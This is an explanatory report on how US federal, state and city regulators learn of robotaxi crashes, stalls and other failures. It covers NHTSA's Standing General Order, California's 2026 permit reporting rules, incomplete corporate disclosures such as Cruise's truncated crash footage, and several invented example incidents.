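# How Regulators Learn of Robotaxi Failures, and What This Shows About Reporting AI Incidents

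## Who oversees robotaxis in a city, and what they can see for themselves

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car that drives itself, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, without needing a human to watch. The conditions may cover the part of town, the weather, the time of day and the type of road. Such a system is Level 4 on the six-level scale of the engineering body SAE International. The driver aids in privately owned cars are mostly Level 2 or below, where a person must supervise the whole time.

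Robotaxis operate in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Las Vegas, among other American cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest fleet. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller fleets. Cruise, a General Motors company, competed with Waymo in San Francisco until a crash in October 2023 led California to suspend its permit.

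Robotaxi failures include collisions, but also incidents without contact, such as a car stopping in a traffic lane and staying there, or driving into the middle of a fire scene. Several public bodies have some responsibility for preventing further failures, and nearly all of them depend on the company to tell them what happened.

### What the car records and who else is involved

A robotaxi must observe its surroundings continuously to drive, so it produces a great deal of evidence. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, DC, lists data on location, speed, trajectory, sensor readings, and activity inside and outside the vehicle. Investigators of a robotaxi crash could therefore have more to work with than the skid marks and driver's memory available after an ordinary crash. In principle, they could review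 camera footage from several sides and a log of what the software detected and did about it, but the company holds all of this data.

State law covers only a small part of the data a robotaxi records. The California Vehicle Code provision in LegalFix's *Section 38750* requires a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must keep that data for three years. The requirement does not cover what the car does after the impact, or incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance. Texas law also requires a recording device. Arizona asks companies for a written statement about their cars before they go driverless, but the statement does not have to cover recorders.

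Company staff also provide remote assistance, which means advising a car or answering for it from a distance. When a Waymo car encounters a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a request to an agent, who replies with advice that the car's system may use or reject. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars in the fleet. A specialist team in the United States deals with crashes and emergency crews, and only that team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. California's rules distinguish a "remote assistant", who gives information or advice, from a "remote driver", who steers or brakes in real time.

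A failure on the street may begin in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away, where no bystander can observe it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry, describes that case and seven companies' answers to questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell how much a fleet depends on people, though the number alone would be hard to interpret because many requests may be trivial. Two weeks after the senator's letter, Waymo published its staffing figures and connection delays, but not how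 often its remote staff step in.

A car should reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails or it leaves the conditions it was designed for. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Texas law uses nearly the same words. Companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull off to the side of the road when they lose timely contact with remote staff, but neither state's definition requires that, and a car stopped in an intersection can be both stable and stopped. Such a stop may lower the risk of a collision and still draw complaints from a fire crew. California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026) recounts that many Waymo cars froze during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, mainly because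 they had trouble at intersections where the signals were dead.

### Who holds the power

In the United States, federal regulators have traditionally overseen vehicle design, while states licensed drivers and shared the policing of the streets with cities. Buckley and colleagues observe that automation blurs the line between vehicle and operator. Arizona and Texas statutes make the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law when it is on. But the system is also vehicle equipment, so it falls under federal authority as well.

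The federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which for a robotaxi is often a software update. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA's standards mostly assume a human driver. There is no overall federal framework for what a developer must demonstrate before its cars go on public roads. NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in December 2024, but it has not advanced since the change of administration. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was developing requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. Meanwhile, NHTSA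 does much of its work after something has gone wrong, so it needs its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes.

States give robotaxi companies permission to operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the testing and deployment of driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits companies to carry passengers in them. Cities have no permitting authority, according to the *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023) from San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA). At the time, San Francisco had the large majority of the state's automated miles.

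In 2024 a state senator, Dave Cortese, tried to change this with a bill that would have let cities of 250,000 people or more cap the number of robotaxis, restrict their hours, set maximum fares and fine them for traffic violations and obstruction, but not ban their safe operation. The staff analysis in California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024) acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about the two state agencies but still recommended removing local control from the bill. Some of its reasons are good. Fare limits protect people who hail a cab on the street without knowing the price, whereas an app shows the price beforehand. The state already required $5 million of insurance. Uncapped local fines might tempt cities to write tickets for revenue. But none of these reasons answers the cities' complaint that the state agencies were not acting on what happened in their streets.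 Cortese withdrew the bill, and in the same week the CPUC upheld its approval of Waymo's expansion to San Mateo County and Los Angeles over the protests of local officials, as Government Technology's *California Approves Waymo's Expansion Beyond San Francisco* reported.

Local governments in Arizona have even less authority. A law that the Arizona Legislature passed in 2021 bars counties, cities and towns from imposing any tax, fee "or other requirement" on automated vehicles or the people who operate them. Airports may charge reasonable fees and choose the pick-up spots. Among state agencies, only the departments of transportation and public safety may enforce the law, and their rules must not be "unreasonable or unduly burdensome". The House voted 59 to 0 for the bill and the Senate 26 to 1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*.

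Texas went further at first, since its earlier law barred both state agencies and cities from regulating the operation of automated cars. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, kept the ban on cities but authorized the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to issue permits. Commercial operators have needed one since May 28, 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department relies largely on the company's own statements. The applicant acknowledges in writing that its cars can obey traffic law, carry a recorder and can reach a minimal risk condition. It also certifies that the state police have its plan for dealing with emergency crews. The department must approve the application if the paperwork is in order.

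Taking the permit away for safety reasons is slower. The department must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public, which the Act defines as having caused, or being likely to cause, serious bodily injury. A car that holds up traffic for an hour would rarely qualify. The department then sends the company a notice with its evidence and allows a reasonable period to fix the problem. It suspends or restricts the permit only if the company fails to certify a fix. The company can demand a hearing, and if 60 days pass without one, the permit comes back automatically.

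Congress may change who oversees robotaxis. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the 2025–2026 Congress, would override state law, though how much is disputed. California's Senate Transportation Committee expects it to nullify the rules of both the DMV and the CPUC. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* says the bill would more narrowly override state and local rules that prohibit deployment, and that it is unlikely to pass in the current session.

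### The city as witness

State and federal agencies therefore do most of the oversight of robotaxis in a city. The city itself is left with its police, fire service and streets.

In California that remainder has grown a little. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 let police send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law, as summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before that, San Francisco's police had not known whether they could cite a car without a driver, or whom to cite. Local emergency officials can now also order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV still decides whether to restrict or suspend a company that does not comply. When San Francisco's leaders wanted firmer rules on cars that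 obstruct emergency crews, they backed a bill in Congress, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported in July.

Austin can't regulate robotaxis but does have "an expectations document," said Rachel Castignoli, a consultant with the city's Smart Mobility Office, in a report by the Austin Monitor. The expectations include information sharing and training for city staff. Austin also publishes a dashboard of incidents, which its transport staff compile each week from other city departments and from calls to the 311 service line. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* warns that nobody has validated the entries and that the dashboard leaves out incidents people mention only on social media. Staff pass what they learn to the companies.

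San Francisco's fire department counted at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which driverless cars obstructed firefighters or an emergency response. City officials learned of the traffic blockages they reported to the CPUC only from 911 calls and social media posts. The witnesses have no stake in the company's success, although the city was campaigning for more authority at the time. These records cannot be used to calculate the rate of stoppages, because they leave out every one that nobody reported. A firefighter standing beside a stalled car also cannot tell whether it has lost its connection, is waiting for a remote assistant, or has followed bad advice from one.

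### Four things a regulator needs

The company can know all of that, but it has reasons to disclose only part of it. The agencies that ask the questions can also suspend its permit, shrink its service area or press for a recall, and plaintiffs may use an admission against it in a lawsuit. Some withholding is legitimate, since footage shows passengers and passers-by, and logs could help a competitor. Buckley and colleagues note that developers often treat their data as proprietary, which leaves gaps in accountability. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or its reputation.

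A regulator gets what it needs from such a source only if the company meets four requirements, and a company can meet some but not others.

*Notice* means the regulator learns that an event happened. *Speed* means it learns in time to protect the next person. Speed matters more with robotaxis than with human drivers, who make mistakes individually. Cars in a fleet share software, so a fault that appears in one car on Monday night may be present in hundreds on Tuesday morning.

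*Completeness* means that the account contains everything relevant to the event: what the car did before, during and after it, what remote staff told the car, and whether the same thing had happened before. *Truth* means that the statements are correct. A company can mislead a regulator with true statements if it leaves something out. In the Cruise case, the DMV knew of the crash and had seen real footage of it, but the footage stopped right after the initial impact, before the car drove over an injured pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit 24 days after the crash, once it had discovered that the footage it had seen was incomplete.

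Careful wording can have the same effect as a short video. According to Markey's office, every company gave assurances that its system would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the school bus case is evidence against this. Waymo itself said that its system "can" reject suggestions. That is still true after the incident, but it doesn't show how often the system fails to do so.

Outsiders can often alert regulators to a robotaxi failure, sometimes quickly. A complete and accurate account usually requires the logs, so someone must have the power to ask for them and know enough to ask. Arizona's transport department, for example, may ask a company for information about a car's safety only when it already has evidence that the car is likely unsafe.

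## The federal crash report: what triggers it, when it is due and what it must say

NHTSA can question a robotaxi company without first having evidence of danger. Federal law lets it order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", and since June 2021 it has used that power to require named companies to report crashes soon after they happen. Its older scheme relied on quarterly reports from manufacturers and was of little use for robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), manufacturers had to report a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify vehicles that could drive themselves. Companies that only operated robotaxis did not have to report at all.

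### Who must report, and what counts as a crash

The Standing General Order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) put their number at 108 in June 2021, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) put it at 106 in May 2026. The current list includes Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. It also includes most large carmakers and many suppliers of parts and software, because the order covers Level 2 driver aids too, under somewhat looser rules. A new company does not have to report crashes until NHTSA adds it to the list, and the agency expects to add about four companies a year.

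A listed company must report a sufficiently serious crash on a publicly accessible road if its vehicle was involved, the automated system was on at the time or shortly before, and the company has notice of the crash. The definitions in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, largely determine which crashes are reported to the agency.

A *crash* is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death, regardless of who is at fault. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering, braking or acceleration contributes, or allegedly contributes, to a collision between two other vehicles. A near miss that leads to no impact, such as a car passing within an inch of a pedestrian, is not a crash.

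*Notice* is broader than in NHTSA's other rules. It means information from any source, inside or outside the company and in any form, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. An allegation counts as notice, so the company can't wait until it has checked the facts. The deadline runs from notice rather than from the crash, so a company that learns of a crash late may report it late without breaking the rule.

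The system counts as *engaged* if it was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Without that margin, a system could hand control to a human one second before impact and the company could treat the result as a human driver's crash. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover and for a driver's possible confusion about who is driving. Since 2023, it has also counted failed attempts to switch the system on as engagement.

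A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat will nearly always meet this test. It might not if a person has taken over remotely, as Tesla's staff can at low speed. If a remote driver has had control for a full minute when the car hits a fence, the company could argue that its automated system was off and that it owes no report.

### Five days or a month

Reports on the most serious crashes are due within five calendar days of notice. For a robotaxi, these are crashes that lead to a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment in any vehicle or the towing of any vehicle, and those in which any vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user". That term includes pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, wheelchair users and anyone else who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels.

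Less serious robotaxi crashes go into a monthly report if they cause property damage that the company reasonably expects to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report the crash if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The report is due on the 15th of the month after the company gets notice. In *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the law firm Sidley calculated that a company that hears of a crash on November 12 has until December 15. A company that hears on the first of a month has about six weeks, and by the time it reports, it may have changed the software in all its cars.

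The table compares the current rules with those in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) and *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). It omits the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which only changed the website where reports are filed. Deadlines run from when a company has notice of the crash.

| | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
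| Death or trip to hospital | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day for any involvement, with an update on day 10 | 1 day for any involvement, with an update on day 10 | 5 days, only for a strike |
| Air bag or tow-away, with none of the above | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days (tow-away for ADS only) |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, all of them | Monthly, all of them | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the ADS car struck something or crashed alone |
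| New information later | Monthly update for any reported crash | Monthly update for any reported crash | Monthly update for five-day reports only, on nine fields |
| A month with no crashes | Report to confirm it | Report to confirm it | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one car | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless the other knows something materially different |
| Maximum fine per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

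The change from one day to five is the best-known difference, but the narrower wording on vulnerable road users also matters. For example, a robotaxi might swerve into a lamp post when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Until June 2025 the company had one day to report this crash, because the pedestrian had influenced the driving. Now the company can leave it for the monthly report unless the pedestrian was struck or the crash had some other serious result.

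An injury that doesn't lead to a hospital visit does not by itself trigger a report. For example, if a van rear-ends a robotaxi, causing $900 of damage and a sore neck for which the passenger sees a family doctor two days later, the company does not have to report the crash.

### What the report must contain

The company fills in a web form. It identifies the vehicle and describes the road surface, the vehicle's movement before the crash, what it hit and the damage. It gives the highest alleged severity of injury and says whether the air bags deployed. It also states how it learned of the crash, what data exist, whether police are investigating and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for.

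The crash narrative, a free-text account of what happened before, during and after the crash, contains most of the explanation. Two reports can have the same entries for speed, damage and injury, but their narratives may show that one car stopped after the impact and the other drove on. When commenters asked for more detail on traffic signals and congestion, NHTSA replied that companies can include such facts in the narrative where relevant. If a company mentions advice from remote staff, that would most naturally go there too.

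A company that lacks some of the information at the deadline must send what it has and explain the gap. If it later receives materially new information, it must update a five-day report by the 15th of the following month. Since 2025 this duty has covered only nine fields, but one of them is the narrative, so the limit excludes less than it seems to. A greater weakness is that the company has no duty to gather more details after its first report, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's web page explaining the data. NHTSA expects companies to update only 4% of five-day ADS reports, or about 112 out of 2,810 a year.

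Companies may ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information: the name of the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To protect words in the narrative, a company must put brackets around them and send a separate letter justifying the claim. NHTSA withholds the words until its chief counsel decides. The agency can still read everything, but the claims keep the information from the public, including engineers at other companies, and NHTSA says it cannot share the information with state governments. Tesla has made such claims for many of its narratives.

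A company that fails to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" risks a civil suit and fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. This requirement was the basis for NHTSA's case against Cruise over its deficient reports on the October 2023 crash.

### Five invented events under the current rule

Suppose that a company runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and that its cars have five bad moments in October 2026.

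On Friday, October 2, one of them clips a cyclist's rear wheel while turning right. The cyclist falls, grazes an elbow and rides home. The car's sensors register the contact, so the company has notice that day. The report is due by Wednesday, October 7, because the car struck and injured a vulnerable road user. Under the 2023 version, NHTSA would have had a first report by Saturday and an update by October 12. Suppose the cyclist goes to hospital on October 20 and her family tells the company. If this changes the highest alleged severity, the company owes an update by November 15, extended to Monday, November 16, because the 15th is a Sunday.

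Suppose a delivery van taps a robotaxi at a red light and scrapes its bumper. Nobody is hurt, and the robotaxi company estimates that the repair will cost $600. The company does not have to report the crash. If the robotaxi had instead rolled back into the van, the company would have to include the crash in its monthly report, because the robotaxi would have struck another vehicle. An estimate of $1,400 would also make the crash reportable, whichever vehicle moved. The company makes this estimate itself, and NHTSA would have little reason to question it if no report is filed.

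A third car stops across the exit of a fire station and holds up an engine for twelve minutes. The company does not have to report this, however much the delay harms the people waiting for the engine, because there was no crash. San Francisco's fire department counted 85 or more obstructions, which would have produced federal reports only where there was also an impact. If the engine scrapes a parked car while squeezing past, the robotaxi may well have contributed to a crash, but the company must report it only if the damage exceeds $1,000 or the scrape has one of the grave results.

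The fourth car drives between the cones into a lane that a road crew has closed. Two workers jump aside and the car stops short of a trench. Because the car hits nothing, the order again does not require the company to report. If the car flattens even one cone, the company must include the crash in its monthly report, because the car has damaged property as the only vehicle involved. NHTSA does consider incidents without a crash when it decides what to investigate, but it would have to learn of this one some other way, such as through a complaint, which anyone can file.

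In the last event, a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag on October 8. A motorcyclist behind it swerves, hits a parked car and goes to hospital, while the robotaxi drives on undamaged. The company learns of the crash on November 20, from a letter by the motorcyclist's lawyer. Because the letter alleges that the robotaxi's braking contributed to the crash, the company has until November 25 to report it, even if it disputes the claim. A report filed that day would reach NHTSA 48 days after the crash and still be on time.

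This case is harder to decide if the robotaxi's rear camera filmed the fall and the footage was on a company server, but nobody had watched it. The definition of notice includes information from vehicle reports, so NHTSA could argue that the company had notice on October 8. The company could answer that it had received a file but did not know what was in it. The definition does not clearly settle which reading is correct.

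### The 2026 renewal and the argument over lighter reporting

The current order runs for three years from April 2025, but it also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. The previous approval ran for three years from March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked for another three years on the lighter 2025 terms. NHTSA also wants to make the order a permanent regulation. While the 2023 version was in force, it announced that it would propose one, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, but in May 2026 it was still only planning to.

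The reasons for the lighter terms are practical. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available every night, weekend and holiday, yet NHTSA concedes that its own follow-up often did not start for several days. Some companies had argued that the rush also led to mistakes. Most companies call or write to the agency straight after a notable crash anyway. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused staff, who could not tell at once that two reports described the same crash. NHTSA estimates that all companies together will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

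The saving is a modest 12,111 hours a year, or about 110 hours for each of roughly 110 companies, and part of it reflects practice and better estimates rather than easier rules. Night staffing is a real cost for a carmaker whose customers own the cars, but less clearly an added cost for a robotaxi company, which needs people on duty whenever its fleet is running. The informal calls are a better argument, but they are voluntary, and the one-day rule mattered most for companies that would not have called. NHTSA's strongest argument is that a report might as well arrive on the fifth day if the agency takes several days to read it, though this holds only while the agency remains that slow.

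NHTSA has the stronger argument on minor crashes. After reading thousands of reports, it concluded that those on "fender benders" were seldom useful, and it designed the new threshold to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. It still requires reports of small crashes in which the automated car hit something or crashed alone, which are more likely to reveal a fault in the driving. Some useful cases will still be excluded. For example, a robotaxi that keeps stopping in odd places may be hit from behind repeatedly, with the damage each time falling below the threshold.

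NHTSA received fourteen comments on the renewal, four of them from one person. Most supported it, though many asked for changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, wanted a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. Others wanted the agency to collect near-misses, mileage or independent verification. NHTSA rejected all of these requests and left the order unchanged.

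Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, also backed the renewal but objected to two features of the order. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argued that companies should rarely if ever be able to hide the details of a crash on a public road. It also criticized the order's definition of notice, citing two fatal crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not set up that programme to transmit crash data. Ford learned of the crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants a company that is technically able to monitor its cars to have a duty to find their crashes.

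NHTSA correctly answered that notice already includes information from "any" source, not only data that the car transmits. But Ford's complaint was that it had received no information from any source. This gap matters less for robotaxis, whose operators own or manage the fleet and receive far more data from it. It could still matter in a case like the motorcyclist's, where the robotaxi suffers no impact and nobody at the company has a reason to look.

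NHTSA argued that verifying the reports would slow them down, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. Those comparisons can expose a crash that a company failed to report, but they are less likely to expose a missing detail that only the car's logs contain, such as what the software detected in the last two seconds. To get that detail, NHTSA has to open an inquiry and request the data, and it would rely on the company's own report to decide whether to do so.

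### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as files that anyone can download, and it expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year. The agency lists several reasons why the number of entries under each company's name does not show which company is safest.

Some crashes appear in the data more than once. Before June 2025, the developer of an automated system and the company operating the car might both report the same collision, and each could add updates. NHTSA assigns a shared number to reports that seem to describe one incident, but the matching can fail when a company omits the vehicle's identification number or gets it wrong. Companies also sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, so some older crashes are in the wrong file. The 2025 version stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so a fall in the count after that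 June may not reflect better driving.

A bigger problem is that companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 6 in half a million. The first reports ten times as many crashes, but its rate is 3 per million miles, a quarter of the second company's 12. Even crash rates would have to be compared with care, because a mile on an empty suburban road at noon is easier to drive than a mile past a row of bars at closing time.

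Commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage to the order. The agency replied that the reports are an early-warning tool and were never meant to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It added that it can request mileage once it investigates a company. But a crash rate could help the agency decide which company to investigate. An operator with few cars and a high crash rate might not stand out among the raw reports until its fleet grew.

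Companies also differ in how many crashes they can detect. A robotaxi with many cameras and a constant data link may register a light scrape that the owner of an ordinary car would never mention to its manufacturer. If two companies have the same number of crashes, the one with better sensors reports more of them. This distorts comparisons between robotaxis and Level 2 cars most of all, because private owners drive Level 2 cars and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA warns against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes. They are more useful as accounts of individual crashes, and readers outside the agency need the narrative to use them that way.

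## What California's permits require companies to report

NHTSA has to order companies to report, but California can make reporting a condition of the permits that the DMV and the CPUC issue. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that require companies to report much more information than before. The revision is its largest since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018.

### Three stages of permission

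A company first tests its cars with a trained driver in the driver's seat, then tests them with nobody in that seat, and finally applies for a deployment permit, which lets it run a commercial service. In June 2026, 36 companies had a permit for testing with a driver and six had received one for testing without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Only three had ever received a deployment permit for cars without a driver, including Cruise, which lost its permit after the October 2023 crash.

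Until April, the DMV set no minimum mileage for moving to the next stage. Now a company with light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode at each testing stage, or 100,000 before deployment, on public roads and throughout the conditions in which it intends to operate. A large company can drive that far quickly. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 60,000 a day, according to the Assembly's figures. A 50,000-mile test can show that a car mishandles a left turn every few hundred miles, but it provides almost no information about severe crashes, which are much rarer.

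The applicant must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV lists 14 subjects it must cover, several of which concern what happens when something goes wrong. The company must describe what makes a car call for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and longest delays on the connection. It must also explain how it investigates incidents, collects crash data, and passes information to the DMV and emergency crews. The DMV may ask outside experts to review this material.

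California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a robotaxi company applying for deployment to disclose its test mileage, along with its federal crash reports, hard-braking events and immobilized cars from the previous 12 months. The company signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. It must also tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, on which days and at what times, so a city learns of the service beforehand even if it cannot refuse it.

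The DMV approves the application if it concludes from the testing that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define this phrase, which gives the department wide discretion. The company must apply again before it adds an area, road type or vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. That application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles.

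Software updates are not on the list of changes that require a new application. A company can change how every car in its fleet drives without asking the DMV first, as long as the cars stay within the approved conditions. As a result, the safety case may describe software that the company has since replaced many times. Requiring approval for every update would be hard to justify, though, because it would also delay fixes.

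### The CPUC's passenger permits

The DMV lets members of the public ride in test cars only if nobody pays. To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the CPUC. The CPUC has pilot and deployment programmes, each with separate versions for cars with and without a safety driver. Companies may charge fares only in the deployment programmes. Applicants that want to carry passengers without a driver must submit a passenger safety plan, because no driver is there to help a rider in trouble.

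Permit holders send the CPUC quarterly data about their trips, such as how far the cars travelled and how many requests for wheelchair-accessible rides they fulfilled. These reports help the CPUC judge whether the service works for passengers, but it can learn little from a count of completed rides about drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. Covington notes that the April rules left the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

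### The new routine reports

Before April, companies had to file fewer routine reports with the DMV once they began commercial service. Since 2014 they had filed annual "disengagement" reports, which covered the times a test driver took over because of a technical failure or another safety concern. These reports were required only for testing, as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains, and the department did not design them for comparing companies. The state also did not require crash reports from deployed cars, although it received them. The Assembly's briefing found that the DMV knew of cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news.

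The new rules drop disengagement reports and require the reports below instead. Monthly reports began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Event or measure | Company testing without a driver | Company with a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Five days or monthly, as under the federal order | Five days or monthly, as under the federal order |
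| Immobilized car | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles driven autonomously | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No report |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | 72 or 24 hours from receipt | 72 or 24 hours from receipt |

The company must send the DMV the "full content" of its federal crash report, so California receives even the confidential parts of the crash narrative, which NHTSA cannot share with the state. If NHTSA rescinds its order, companies must keep reporting to the DMV on the June 2025 terms. A company with a deployment permit must also confirm to the DMV when it has had no crashes in a reporting period, a confirmation NHTSA stopped requiring last year.

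California has also adopted the federal thresholds, so minor crashes that companies do not report to NHTSA will not reach the DMV through these reports either.

After a crash report, the DMV may ask for camera footage, speeds, and the system's steering and braking commands. The rule's examples cover the 30 seconds before the collision, as does the mandatory recorder. The DMV can also ask for data from after the impact, but it has to do so on its own initiative.

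California requires companies to report the autonomous miles driven by each vehicle, so the DMV can calculate crash rates for the state. NHTSA rejected a request to require mileage reports.

The immobilization reports are the most useful addition for cities. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so somebody must retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. According to the Assembly's briefing, the company must report how many minutes the car was stopped, what staff tried before somebody drove it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. The company must also disclose whether several of its cars stopped at once.

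But the definition leaves out a car that recovers. If a robotaxi blocks a lane for 25 minutes and then drives off after advice from a remote assistant, it does not count, because nobody retrieved it or drove it. The definition could therefore exclude much of the worst episode on record, the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more and dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. According to the Assembly's briefing, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. A threshold based on minutes would have counted those stops regardless of how they ended.

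Reports on deployed robotaxis are also due later than reports on driverless testing, even though the deployed fleets are larger and carry paying passengers. If a deployed robotaxi stalls on October 1, the company does not have to report it until December 31, whereas the same stall in driverless testing would be reported to the DMV in mid-November. A report filed at the end of the year may help the DMV spot a pattern, but it comes too late to prevent a similar stall the day after the first.

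Companies in testing must also report hard braking, defined as braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). This applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes many city streets. Companies with a deployment permit do not have to report hard braking at all. Yet sudden braking can contribute to a robotaxi being hit from behind, and the Assembly cites an analysis in which 58% of autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

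### One traffic violation, from officer to company to DMV

In September 2025 a driverless car made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The officers could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, created a substitute for a ticket, the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since July 1, 2026.

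Suppose a robotaxi makes the same turn at 9 p.m. on Monday, October 5, 2026. An officer pulls it over, gives their name and department, and can tell the company's remote staff that a notice is coming. The officer then records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated driving system was on.

That confirmation may take some effort. The rules require a light or other indicator inside the cabin to show when the system is driving. San Francisco's SFMTA had complained that a revised draft dropped the requirement for an indicator that emergency crews could read from outside. An officer who stops the car can look through the window or ask the remote staff, but it is harder to tell whether the system is driving when the car is only passing by.

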